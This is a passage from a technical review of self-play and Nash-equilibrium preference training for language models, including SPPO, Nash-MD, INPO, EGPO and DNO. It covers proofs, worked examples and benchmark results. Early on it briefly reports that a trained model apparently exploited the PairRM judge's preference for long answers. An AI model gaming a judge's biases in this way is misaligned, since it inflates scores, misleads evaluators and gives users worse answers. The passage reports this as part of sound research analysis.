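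Progress on other tests was less steady. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Mistral rose from 12.6 to 23.3. On MT-Bench, it fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the six benchmarks also used in the SPIN experiments, went from 65.74 to 66.67, then 66.75, then 66.40. Most of the final drop came from GSM8K, which fell from 44.35 to 42.68. Wu and colleagues suggest that optimising for human preferences, as simulated by PairRM, may not improve general ability and can even harm it. Llama's average, however, kept rising, from 68.37 to 70.29.

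These benchmarks do not measure distance from the equilibrium that SPPO targets, because PairRM defines that equilibrium, while GPT-4 or an answer key determines the scores. Wu and colleagues also compared their Mistral models in pairs using PairRM as the judge. Each SPPO model beat its predecessor, but the third IPO model beat the third SPPO model. A model at equilibrium would win at least half the time against every opponent, so, barring sampling error, this loss shows that SPPO had not reached equilibrium.

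Wu and colleagues blame PairRM's bias toward longer answers. IPO's last model seems to have exploited this bias, with answers averaging 2,760 characters. If they are right, the equilibrium of the PairRM game also favours long answers, and a model that reached it might do worse under a better judge.

### What a step size of 1,000 asks for

The theorem requires a small η, but Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. With five responses, estimated win rates can range from 0.1 to 0.9, since each response ties with itself. The targets for the log-ratios can therefore range from −400 to 400 (own calculation). The 300-token response above had a log-probability of −153. Its log-ratio can rise by at most 153, which would bring its probability to one, so it cannot reach a target of 400.

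The ideal update with the correct normaliser would also be extreme. If two responses have win rates of 0.55 and 0.54, a single round at η = 1,000 changes their relative probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the policy would give nearly the same response to a prompt every time. The trained models evidently still varied their responses. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the third Mistral model and used PairRM to choose the best, the AlpacaEval score rose from 28.53 to 32.13, so the model was still producing answers of noticeably different quality.

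Training most likely stopped long before the loss reached its minimum. The model used in the next round had trained for one pass over 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 313 steps. The learning rate schedule covered 18 passes, with a warmup over the first tenth to a peak of 5 × 10^(−7). If training followed that schedule, the learning rate was still rising when the pass ended and had reached just over half its peak (own calculation).

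Far from the minimum, the exact target has little effect on training. If a log-ratio has moved by 10 towards a target of 400, the remaining error is 390, so the gradient is almost as large as at the start. Training then behaves much like an ordinary policy gradient method, which raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward, here P̂ − 1/2. Wu and colleagues also note the connection with policy gradients, and one of their tests is consistent with this reading. When they estimated win rates from only two responses, the largest possible target fell from 400 to 250, but the third-round score fell only from 28.53 to 28.26.

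This makes it harder to attribute SPPO's results to the game theory. Wu and colleagues credit stronger regularisation from the multiplicative update for the moderate growth in answer length, but η = 1,000 corresponds to a penalty weight of only 0.001 on moving away from the previous policy. The short training and small learning rate probably did more to limit how far the model moved. The separate targets for winners and losers may still have helped, since a gap between the two is not enough to minimise the loss.

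### Overconfident wins between similar responses

SPPO treats the preference model's probabilities as exact, so errors in them become training targets. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often gives a win probability near 0 or 1 when two responses mean almost the same thing, although a well-calibrated probability would be close to 0.5. SPPO then pushes the two responses apart as strongly as it would a good answer and a bad one, so the model learns from whatever small difference decided the comparison.

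When Swamy and colleagues flipped some preference labels at random, SPO matched a method with a learned reward model on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They suggest that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

S-SPPO adds two corrections. The first measures the similarity S of the two selected responses with a small text encoder and moves the estimated win rate towards one half:

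P_c = 1/2 + (1 − S)( P̂ − 1/2 )

For a response with a win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95, P_c is 0.52, which reduces the SPPO target from 400 to 20 (own calculation). The second correction adds a penalty when the language model's internal representations of the two responses are too alike, which is meant to keep the model able to distinguish them.

After three rounds with the same prompts, base models and PairRM judge, S-SPPO had a higher length-controlled AlpacaEval score than SPPO for both Llama (40.95 vs. 38.77) and Mistral (30.84 vs. 28.53). The paper's claim that S-SPPO doubled Mistral's score compares the final length-controlled score with the starting raw win rate of 14.72, rather than with the starting length-controlled score of 17.11.

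With a newer GPT-4 Turbo judge, Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on Llama. SPPO scored 44.79, the penalty alone 45.20, the similarity correction alone 46.16, and both together 47.46. The penalty's contribution is surprising because the penalty has a weight of 1 and depends on a cosine, so it can change the loss by at most 2. Moving a log-ratio by one unit towards a target of 400, by contrast, changes the squared error by about 800 (own calculation). The penalty could matter more for pairs whose targets the similarity correction has brought close to zero. The table does not give the spread across repeated runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

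The evidence that ordinary SPPO deteriorates is also thin. Llama's Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 in the first SPPO round to 29.8 in the third, which the paper calls a severe collapse. With S-SPPO, it rose from 30.0 to 31.5. With 500 prompts, a score of 30% has a standard error of about two points (own calculation), although using the same prompts for each model makes the comparison somewhat more precise. SPPO's AlpacaEval scores rose in every round with both judges. The evidence that S-SPPO trains a slightly better model is stronger than the evidence that SPPO is unstable.

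Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the game remains constant-sum after the similarity correction, because S is symmetric. The average policy therefore still converges at a rate of 1/√T, but to the equilibrium of the corrected game. If one response beats every other, it still does so after the correction as long as no similarity equals one. If the preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium can move a long way. If A and B in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs had a similarity of 0, A's margin over B would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the equilibrium would change from (0.333, 0.222, 0.444) to (0.556, 0.370, 0.074) (own calculation). C, which beats A, would lose most of its probability because less of it is needed to offset A's smaller advantage over B.

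The proof for the second correction is weaker. It shows that an opponent's win rate can exceed one half by at most 2λM, where λ here is the weight of the penalty and M is its largest size. With λ = 1 and M = 1, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a win rate can exceed one half by at most 0.5 (own calculation).

A text encoder may also miss a small change that reverses the meaning of a response, such as a minus sign in a calculation. The correction would then weaken a useful training signal but not reverse it, because PairRM still determines which response wins.

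## How can the final model be made to converge?

The final model can converge if every update also pulls the policy towards a frozen reference policy. This pull changes the game, so the policy converges to a regularised equilibrium that depends on both the reference and the preferences. The last iterate of Nash-MD, proposed by Munos and colleagues, converges to this equilibrium, and several later methods converge faster. To reach the equilibrium of the original game, a method has to weaken the pull or keep moving the reference, and both require more computation. Most of the proofs assume exact updates and known win rates.

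### One target for each reference policy

In the regularised game, the first player's payoff against an opponent π' is

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ)

Each player's penalty goes to the opponent, so the game is still constant-sum. Its equilibrium, introduced earlier, is the policy that is the best reply to itself:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*)/τ )

This equation does not give π* directly, because π* appears on both sides. It does determine π* uniquely. Suppose two policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy it. Take the logarithm of each equation, subtract one from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y), and add up over all responses. The left-hand side becomes KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁), and the right-hand side becomes

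(1/τ) [ P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are one half each, and the last two add up to one, so the bracket is zero. Both divergences must then be zero, so the policies are the same. The proof by Munos and colleagues uses the same cancellation. The equilibrium of the unregularised game need not be unique. For example, if all responses tie, every policy is an equilibrium.

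An example with two responses, A and B, shows how the reference affects the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 and τ = 0.1. A's win rate is 0.4 higher than B's against any opponent, so the equilibrium adds 0.4/τ = 4 to A's log-odds under the reference. This raises A's probability to 0.98 if the reference gives it 0.5, and to 0.36 if the reference gives it 0.01 (own calculation). In the unregularised game, the equilibrium always gives A in both cases.

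An opponent that always answers A wins 76% of the time against the policy that gives A 36% of the time. That opponent loses in the regularised game because its penalty for leaving the reference is 0.46, while the policy's is 0.10. The plain duality gap of a regularised equilibrium is at most 2τL, where L is the largest value of log(1/μ(y)) (own calculation). For the 300-token response in the previous section, log(1/μ(y)) was 153. If no response had a higher value, τ would have to be about 0.0003 or less for this bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

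### How Nash-MD reaches the regularised equilibrium

Nash-MD is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy step by step while penalising the distance moved in each step. One round with step size η has three steps. The first computes a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

The second finds each response's win rate against this mixture, which serves as the opponent. The third uses the win rates to update the mixture:

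π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t^μ) )

The update looks like SPPO's, except that the mixture replaces the current policy as both the opponent and the starting point. In the two-response example with the 0.01 reference and η = 1, each round reduces the remaining gap in log-odds by a tenth. Starting from the reference, A's probability rises to 0.12 after 10 rounds, 0.25 after 20 and 0.34 after 40, and converges to 0.36 (own calculation).

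Munos and colleagues prove that every round satisfies

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²

For SPPO, the corresponding divergence never falls when the equilibrium gives every response some probability. The difference comes from the mixture. Moving to the mixture changes the divergence by an amount that depends on the penalties of π* and π_t^μ, and the update changes it by an amount that depends on the win rate of π* against π_t^μ. These changes sum to at most η times (one half minus the regularised win rate of π* against π_t^μ). Since π* is the equilibrium, that win rate is at least one half, so the sum cannot be positive. If the opponent were π_t, the penalties and the win rate would refer to different policies and would not combine this way.

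With a constant step size, the term 2η² leaves a permanent error of up to 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues remove it by letting the steps shrink as η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), which gives

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/( τ²(T+1) )

The bound covers the last iterate and does not depend on the number of possible responses, but it is weak for small τ. The reference policy already satisfies KL(π*‖μ) ≤ 1/(2τ), so the bound gives no new information until about 16/τ rounds have passed (own calculation). That is 160 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 2,000 at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments.

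With a constant step size, Nash-MD settles at a point with a permanent error (own calculation). At that point, its opponent π_t^μ is exactly the regularised equilibrium for a slightly larger penalty weight, τ/(1 − ητ), and its policy is the best reply to that opponent. In the A-B-C cycle with an even reference, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, A's probability settles at 0.401 instead of 0.392. The KL divergence is about 0.0002, while the bound allows up to 20.

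### From the theorem to a language model

A language model cannot easily sample from the geometric mixture of two distributions over whole responses. Munos and colleagues mix the next-token distributions instead, which gives a different distribution over complete responses, and they leave the size of the difference to future work. They also replace the exact update with a single gradient step, in a version called Nash-MD-PG. The model writes a response y, the mixture writes a response y', and the policy moves along

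∇ log π(y) ( P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log( π(y)/μ(y) ) )

The share of the reference in the mixture is now a separate setting, β, which stays constant during training. At β = 0 the model plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays only against the reference. For values in between, the calculation above applies with β in place of ητ, so the opponent at the fixed point is the equilibrium for a penalty weight of τ/(1 − β), which is 14% higher than τ at β = 0.125. At β = 1, the policy is the best reply to the reference, which gives A a probability of 0.576 in the A-B-C cycle (own calculation). The fixed point of Nash-MD-PG is therefore generally not the regularised equilibrium unless β is zero, and Munos and colleagues do not expect the last iterate to converge when β is zero.

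Nash-EMA uses a different opponent, a model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. The idea comes from fictitious play, in which each new strategy is the best reply to the mixture of all earlier ones. Averaging weights only approximates averaging policies, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights, and Munos and colleagues do not prove that Nash-EMA converges. If it does converge, its limit is the regularised equilibrium (own calculation). Once the policy stops changing, the averaged weights approach the policy's own, so the policy ends up playing against itself, and only the regularised equilibrium is its own best reply.

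A third route starts from IPO. In its online version, the current policy writes both responses, y and y', and training minimises

( log( π(y)/μ(y) ) − log( π(y')/μ(y') ) − (I − 1/2)/τ )²

where I is one if y wins the comparison and zero if it loses. The gradient does not pass through the sampling. Averaged over all pairs, this gradient is −4/τ times the Nash-MD-PG gradient with β = 0 (own calculation). Minimising the online IPO loss is thus self-play in the regularised game, although the loss never mentions an opponent. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the result to a 2024 paper by Calandriello and colleagues, which showed that online IPO converges to the regularised equilibrium but gave no rate. They add that the match also holds sample by sample. Each pair of responses gives the same gradient as a standard policy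 gradient estimator that uses one response as the baseline for the other.

### Mirror descent and why the penalty stops the circling

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows the plainer form of mirror descent. Its ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

The opponent is the current policy, so there is no need to sample from a mixture. Setting τ to zero turns the update into SPPO's. INPO fits the update by least squares on the difference between two responses, which cancels the normalising constant that SPPO has to approximate.

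Self-play makes the policy spiral outwards, as in SPPO, while the exponent 1 − ητ in the update pulls it back in. In the A-B-C cycle with τ = 0.1 and step size η = 1, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by about 8.5% per round once the policy is near it. Above a step size of about 5.3, the outward motion is stronger than the pull and the policy moves away from the equilibrium (own calculation).

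If η is constant, the opponents π_t^μ in Nash-MD follow the INPO update exactly, with a step size of η(1 − ητ) and a penalty weight of τ/(1 − ητ) (own calculation). The two methods differ in which of two related sequences counts as the output and in how tight a bound has been proved for it. According to Munos and colleagues, MTPO, which Shani and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same update as INPO and converges in its last iterate, but at a speed that depends on 1/μ_min. Here μ_min is the smallest positive probability under the reference, so 1/μ_min is extremely large for whole responses.

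Magnetic preference optimization builds on magnetic mirror descent, which charges the penalty on the new policy rather than the current one. In its standard form the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

The fixed point is the same regularised equilibrium. The "magnet" is the reference μ. The method occasionally moves μ, which changes the final target.

### Looking one step ahead

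Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt the extragradient method, which takes a trial step before the real one. The trial step is the INPO update and produces a policy π_{t+1/2}. The algorithm then returns to π_t and repeats the update against the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}) )

Each response is thus judged against an estimate of the opponent's next policy. This counters the circling even without a penalty. In the A-B-C cycle with τ = 0 and η = 1, the SPPO update moves a policy near the equilibrium 1.3% further away in each round, while the extragradient update moves it 1.3% closer (own calculation).

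With exact updates and a small enough step size, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*‖π_0)

so the error shrinks by a constant factor in every round, which optimisation theory calls linear convergence. If the win rates are noisy but unbiased, with independent errors of variance σ² for each response, the bound gains a constant term of 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. Noise leaves the speed unchanged but sets a floor, and the floor can be high. With ten possible responses, τ = 0.1 and one comparison per response, it is 34, although the reference policy itself is never more than 5 away from the equilibrium. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would take about 340 comparisons per response in every half-step (own calculation).

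The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(τ + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the steps become too small to be useful. This restriction seems to come from the proof rather than the method. Zhou and colleagues bound a sum over the table of win probabilities by |Y|, but the table's largest entry, which is at most one, is a sufficient bound. Using it changes the condition to η ≤ 1/(τ + 3), which doesn't depend on the number of responses (own calculation).

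EGPO also aims to avoid nested optimisation. In INPO and exact Nash-MD, each update is the solution of a training problem, which a real run solves only approximately, and the errors can build up. Zhou and colleagues show that one gradient step on an online IPO loss reproduces an EGPO half-step exactly. The result requires a table with a separate parameter for every response, and pairs in the loss that are sampled uniformly from all responses. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so in practice Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. With a neural network, a gradient step also changes the probabilities of many responses at once, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

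### Guarantees when the policy is a network

Tiapkin and colleagues drop the assumption that the policy is a table of probabilities and study gradient steps on its parameters. For plain self-play, and so for online IPO, they prove last-iterate convergence only if τ exceeds a threshold that depends on how the policy changes with its parameters. Convergence is hard to prove because a step that improves the policy also changes its opponent, and so changes the best reply used as the benchmark. A strong penalty limits how much the best reply changes. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the threshold is necessary or an artefact of the analysis, since similar methods converge without it when they update probabilities directly.

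To avoid the threshold, they add a second penalty, with weight ρ, for moving away from the previous policy π_k. The next policy is the equilibrium of this more heavily regularised game:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ μ(y)^(τ/(τ+ρ)) π_k(y)^(ρ/(τ+ρ)) exp( P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/(τ+ρ) )

This is a proximal point method, in which the update uses the win rate against the new policy instead of the old one. The second penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the fixed point is still the regularised equilibrium for μ and τ. If each game is solved exactly, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/(2ρ) per outer step. A larger ρ makes each game easier to solve but increases the number of games.

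Self-play gradient steps solve each game approximately. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy is within ε of the equilibrium after about 1/ε² comparisons in the simplest case, with a single prompt and a table of responses, and after about 1/ε⁴ with many prompts. The proof assumes regularity conditions, including that the gradient stays large whenever the policy is far from optimal. These conditions hold for tables and some other parametrisations, up to an error for what the policy class cannot represent, but no one has shown that they hold for a transformer.

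Nash Prox, the version for language models, differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It replaces π_k with a slowly moving average of past weights and trains with an online IPO loss that measures log-ratios against both this average and the reference. The average resembles the opponent in Nash-EMA, but here it limits how fast the policy changes while the policy continues to play against itself.

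### How the guarantees compare

The rates below are for exact updates, except in the last row. In the second column, "original" means the equilibrium without a penalty.

| Method | Equilibrium | Which policy converges | Proven rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | 8/(τ²(T+1)) in KL | Shrinking steps |
| INPO | Regularised | Last in KL, average in duality gap | About 1/T in KL, 1/√T in duality gap | Log-ratios to the reference stay bounded |
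| Magnetic preference optimization | Regularised; original if the reference moves | Last | (1+ητ)^(−T); no rate for the original | Each regularised game solved before the reference moves |
| EGPO | Regularised; original if τ is tiny | Last | (1−ητ)^T; about 1/(ηε) rounds for a gap of ε in the original | Small steps; even reference for the original |
| Proximal point with self-play gradients | Regularised | Last | About 1/ε² comparisons for one prompt, 1/ε⁴ for many | Regularity of the policy's gradients |

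The rates for INPO and magnetic preference optimization come from a similar table by Zhou and colleagues, but three entries in that table need qualifying. Zhou and colleagues list INPO as converging in its last iterate, but they note in their appendix that its bound on the duality gap covers only the average policy. They also note that nobody has verified INPO's assumption of bounded log-ratios. They put "No" for last-iterate convergence of online mirror descent, although Munos and colleagues report such a result for MTPO, which uses the same update. In Zhou and colleagues' own simulations, mirror descent performed about as well as EGPO when the penalty was large. The table lists EGPO as reaching the original equilibrium in about 1/ε rounds, but the theorem requires 1/(ηε), and its limit on η adds a factor of |Y| unless one uses the tighter argument above.

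### Moving the reference to reach the original equilibrium

EGPO approaches the original equilibrium by using a small τ from the start. For a duality gap of ε, Zhou and colleagues set τ to ε/(4 log|Y|) and use a uniform distribution over all responses as the reference. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of 300 tokens and ε = 0.1, τ would be about 7 × 10^(−6). Even at a step size of 1/3, the error bound would take more than 400,000 rounds to fall by a factor of e (own calculation).

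The alternative is to keep τ at a moderate value and reset the reference. One solves the regularised game with reference ν_k, makes the solution the new reference ν_{k+1}, and repeats. Magnetic preference optimization does this, as does COMAL, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that Tiapkin and colleagues describe as a practical form of the proximal point method. Each solution satisfies

ν_{k+1}(y) ∝ ν_k(y) exp( P(y ≻ ν_{k+1})/τ )

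This is SPPO's update with η = 1/τ, except that the win rate is against the new policy. That one difference reverses the result of the previous section. For any equilibrium π* of the original game,

KL(π*‖ν_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖ν_k) − KL(ν_{k+1}‖ν_k)

so every reset brings the policy closer by at least the distance it has just moved (own calculation). In the A-B-C cycle with τ = 0.1, each of the first three solutions has about a quarter of the previous divergence:

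| Games solved | A | B | C | KL from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0378 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.225 | 0.383 | 0.0094 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.439 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.459 | 0.0007 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0 |

With τ = 1, each game would be easier to solve, but near the equilibrium each reset would reduce the divergence by less than 3% (own calculation).

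Each row of this table represents a complete training run with new responses and comparisons. The bound also assumes that each run reaches its equilibrium. If a run stops short, its error carries over into the next reference. Zhou and colleagues list magnetic preference optimization as converging asymptotically to the original equilibrium, meaning that the policy eventually converges but no one has bounded how long it takes.

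Resetting also removes the protection that the reference provided. In the two-response example where the reference gives A a probability of 0.01, each reset adds 4 to the log-odds, so A's probability goes from 0.36 to 0.97 and then to 0.999 (own calculation). This is an improvement if A is the better answer, but if the preference model prefers A by mistake, the resets remove the penalty that would have limited the damage.

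### When the model never samples the better response

The theorems about exact updates assume that every response's win rate is known, but a real run yields win-rate data only for responses that some policy has generated. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can delay convergence by a time that grows exponentially in 1/τ.

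Suppose a response has a probability of e^(−25) under the reference, about one in 72 billion, and beats the only alternative 90% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the regularised equilibrium adds 40 to the response's log-odds and produces it almost every time. INPO would need tens of billions of samples, on average, to draw the response once (own calculation).

Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO runs into this problem. If it draws n samples in each of T rounds and

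4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ))

then with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round. For δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this covers any run with fewer than about nine billion samples. At τ = 0.1 it covers no run of practical length (own calculation). The result is about one worst-case game, so it does not show that INPO usually fails. It does show that the rate of 1/T for exact updates cannot carry over to every game in which INPO has to discover the win rates itself.

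Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), uses a separate explorer policy to seek out responses on which the current policy could still differ a lot from some alternative policy that fits the data collected so far. ENPO compares these with responses from an earlier policy. An added loss term keeps each new policy close to the previous one by rewarding it for assigning high likelihood to the previous policy's samples.

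Nan and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as √T, with no factor that is exponential in 1/τ. The proof assumes bounded log-ratios between policies and a finite policy class that contains nearly every ideal update. The bound also depends on a measure of how hard the game is to explore, and the number of comparisons per round grows as the cube of the round number. A second algorithm, BENPO, lowers the total duality gap to the order of log(T)/τ. It requires a class of candidate preference models that contains the true one. It also requires a subroutine that solves each estimated game outright, the step that iterative methods were meant to avoid.

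Neither theorem guarantees that the last policy is good. ENPO returns either an equal mixture of its policies or the one with the smallest duality gap. BENPO's bound on the sum of the gaps implies only that some policy in the run has a small gap. Picking that policy requires measuring the duality gap, which is not feasible for a language model.

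## How close do trained models come to the equilibrium?

Nobody has yet shown how close a trained language model comes to the equilibrium of its preference model. Researchers have measured the distance in small artificial games, but for language models they report win rates against a few other models. These win rates can rule out that a model is at the equilibrium but can't confirm it, because an untested opponent might beat the model.

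### What would count as evidence

A duality gap close to zero would be the most direct evidence that a model is near the equilibrium, but researchers can compute the gap only for games with few responses. Zhou and colleagues simulated such games with the policy stored as a table of probabilities. With exact updates, EGPO's regularised duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale until it reached the limit of numerical precision. Nash-MD levelled off at a larger gap, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when the penalty was large. Tiapkin and colleagues used a neural network as the policy and gave it a different random game with each prompt. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, and EGPO's extra step was not enough to keep training stable.

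One could freeze the finished policy and train another model to beat it, using the same preference model as judge. If this opponent wins a share w of the comparisons, the duality gap is at least 2w − 1. If it wins no more than half, either the policy may be near the equilibrium or the opponent may be weak. Munos and colleagues trained one model solely to beat their supervised starting model, and it won 93% of the time according to the preference model used in training. A model trained by self-play beat the same starting model 98% of the time. The KL penalty could explain the specialised model's lower win rate only if its KL divergence from the reference was at least 6 lower than the self-play model's (own calculation).

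Another test takes less compute because it needs no trained opponent. It draws several responses from the policy, has the training judge pick the best, and compares that response with a fresh one from the policy. At the equilibrium of the unpenalised game, no response beats the policy more than half the time, so the picked response should not either. If the policy still varies its answers and the judge ranks them in a strict order, the best of 16 wins 94% of the time (own calculation). The last SPPO model trained from Mistral improved when PairRM, its training judge, picked the best of 16 answers. This suggests that the model would fail the test, although GPT-4 did the scoring. The test does not work for a regularised equilibrium, which keeps some of the reference policy's variety, so the picked response can win more than half the time even at equilibrium.

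The training judge defines the equilibrium, so only that judge can be used to measure how far a model is from it. An independent judge is needed to test whether a model closer to the equilibrium also gives better answers.

### Summaries under two judges

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with held-out human choices 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. All policies started from the same supervised model and trained for 10,000 steps. They mainly varied β, the share of the reference policy in the opponent, from 0 (self-play) to 1 (playing only against the reference). They also trained a conventional model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to maximise the reward model's score.

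The table gives win rates in per cent according to the training judge and to PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model. The last two columns show how often the strongest of the other 13 models beat the model in that row.

| β | Against RLHF, training judge | Against RLHF, PaLM 2 | Strongest opponent, training judge | Strongest opponent, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
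| 0.125 | 76.9 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| 0.25 | 75.2 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| 0.375 | 74.4 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| 0.5 | 66.1 | 50.1 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| 0.625 | 45.0 | 43.6 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 28.4 | 84.7 | 76.2 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 92.1 | 85.2 |

The paper labels the training judge's figures as regularised preferences, but they appear to be plain win rates. With τ = 0.008, no policy can have a regularised win rate above 1 + τ log τ = 0.961 against the reference (own calculation), and several of the figures exceed that.

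The model with β = 0.125 did best, and no other model beat it under either judge. Self-play lost to it 54.7% of the time according to the training judge, so self-play's duality gap was at least 0.09. The gap was at least 0.84 for the model trained only against the reference. These comparisons give no such lower bound for the β = 0.125 model, but its gap could still be large. For example, an opponent could win every comparison on half the prompts and lose every one on the other half, scoring 50% overall. A policy that copied this opponent only on the prompts where it wins would do far better.

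β = 0.125 probably did best because mixing in the reference made training more stable. A better target is an unlikely explanation, since self-play has the regularised equilibrium as its fixed point, while β = 0.125 leads to a point slightly away from it. Part of the advantage may be chance. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rate against RLHF falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1% as β increases from 0.125 to 0.375. These changes exceed the sampling error of about 2.3 points for each figure, which suggests that results vary by several points from one training run to another.

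The two judges' results differ most for self-play, which beat RLHF 74% of the time under the training judge but only 49% under PaLM 2. The training judge naturally favours models trained on its own preferences, so a model can get closer to this smaller judge's equilibrium without writing summaries that a larger judge prefers. Munos and colleagues warn against using these results to rank Nash methods against RLHF, because the Nash methods were trained on a preference model and RLHF on a separate reward model.

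The experiment also includes a rare test of averaging. With PaLM 2 as the judge, Nash-EMA's weight-averaged model beat the final policy 66% of the time at the slower averaging rate but only 48% at the faster one. Nash-EMA averages weights rather than policies, so this does not test the average iterate in the theorems.

### Direct Nash Optimization: from the derived loss to DPO

Rosset and colleagues introduced Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in 2024. Its ideal update is the same as SPPO's, with a penalty weight β in place of 1/η. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, set out the derivation and compare it with the procedure that Rosset and colleagues ran. For two responses y and y', define

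Δ* = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)

Δ = β log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − β log( π(y')/π_t(y') )

DNO minimises the cross-entropy

−σ(Δ*) log σ(Δ) − σ(−Δ*) log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest when Δ equals Δ*. The difference between the log-ratios then matches the difference between the win rates, as the ideal update requires, and the normalising constant cancels. As with SPPO, the guarantee covers the equal mixture of all policies. Each exact update also beats its predecessor, with a win rate of at least 1/2 + β KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t). This does not imply progress towards the equilibrium. In the A-B-C cycle, the same update beats its predecessor in every round while moving further away.

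The practical version replaces this loss with DPO. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a stronger model adds a "gold" response. An annotator model scores all of them. The policy then trains on the pairs with a large difference in score and on some pairs from earlier rounds. In the original experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the gold responses and did the scoring. After six rounds, a 7B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

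DPO corresponds to a target probability of one for the better response. The derived target, σ(Δ*), never exceeds 0.73 because win rates differ by at most one. If the two win rates are 0.9 and 0.1 and β = 0.1, the derived loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 8. At that point, the DPO gradient still pushes them apart at 62% of its initial size, and the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite difference (own calculation).

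Rosset and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the win rates and β by the same constant, which leaves the ideal update unchanged and brings the target closer to one. In the example, a target of 0.99 requires a factor of 5.7. A DPO coefficient of 0.1 then corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.017, and the ideal difference between the log-ratios rises to 46 (own calculation). Selecting pairs with a large margin is meant to keep this factor small. But a two-point gap on a scoring rubric does not correspond to a known difference in win rate, so the selection does not guarantee a good approximation.

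A more basic problem is that each response gets a single score, so the labels for a prompt can never form a cycle. The practical algorithm therefore discards the cyclic preferences that would make the Nash equilibrium differ from the highest-scoring response.

### An independent study of DNO

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical algorithm and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They split 63,967 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round. The model wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o added a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. They then trained the model using DPO with β = 0.1 on pairs in which the winner scored at least 5 and the loser at least two points less. The required gap was only one point when the model's own response beat GPT-4o's, to allow for GPT-4o's tendency to rate its own writing too highly. From the second round on,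 they reused up to 30% of the previous round's pairs unchanged.

Llama's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, then 41.6%, then 45.3%, and Mistral's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. A single run of DPO on UltraFeedback's existing responses reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. The trained Llama model also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4%, but other preference-training methods have also lifted small models above larger ones on this benchmark.

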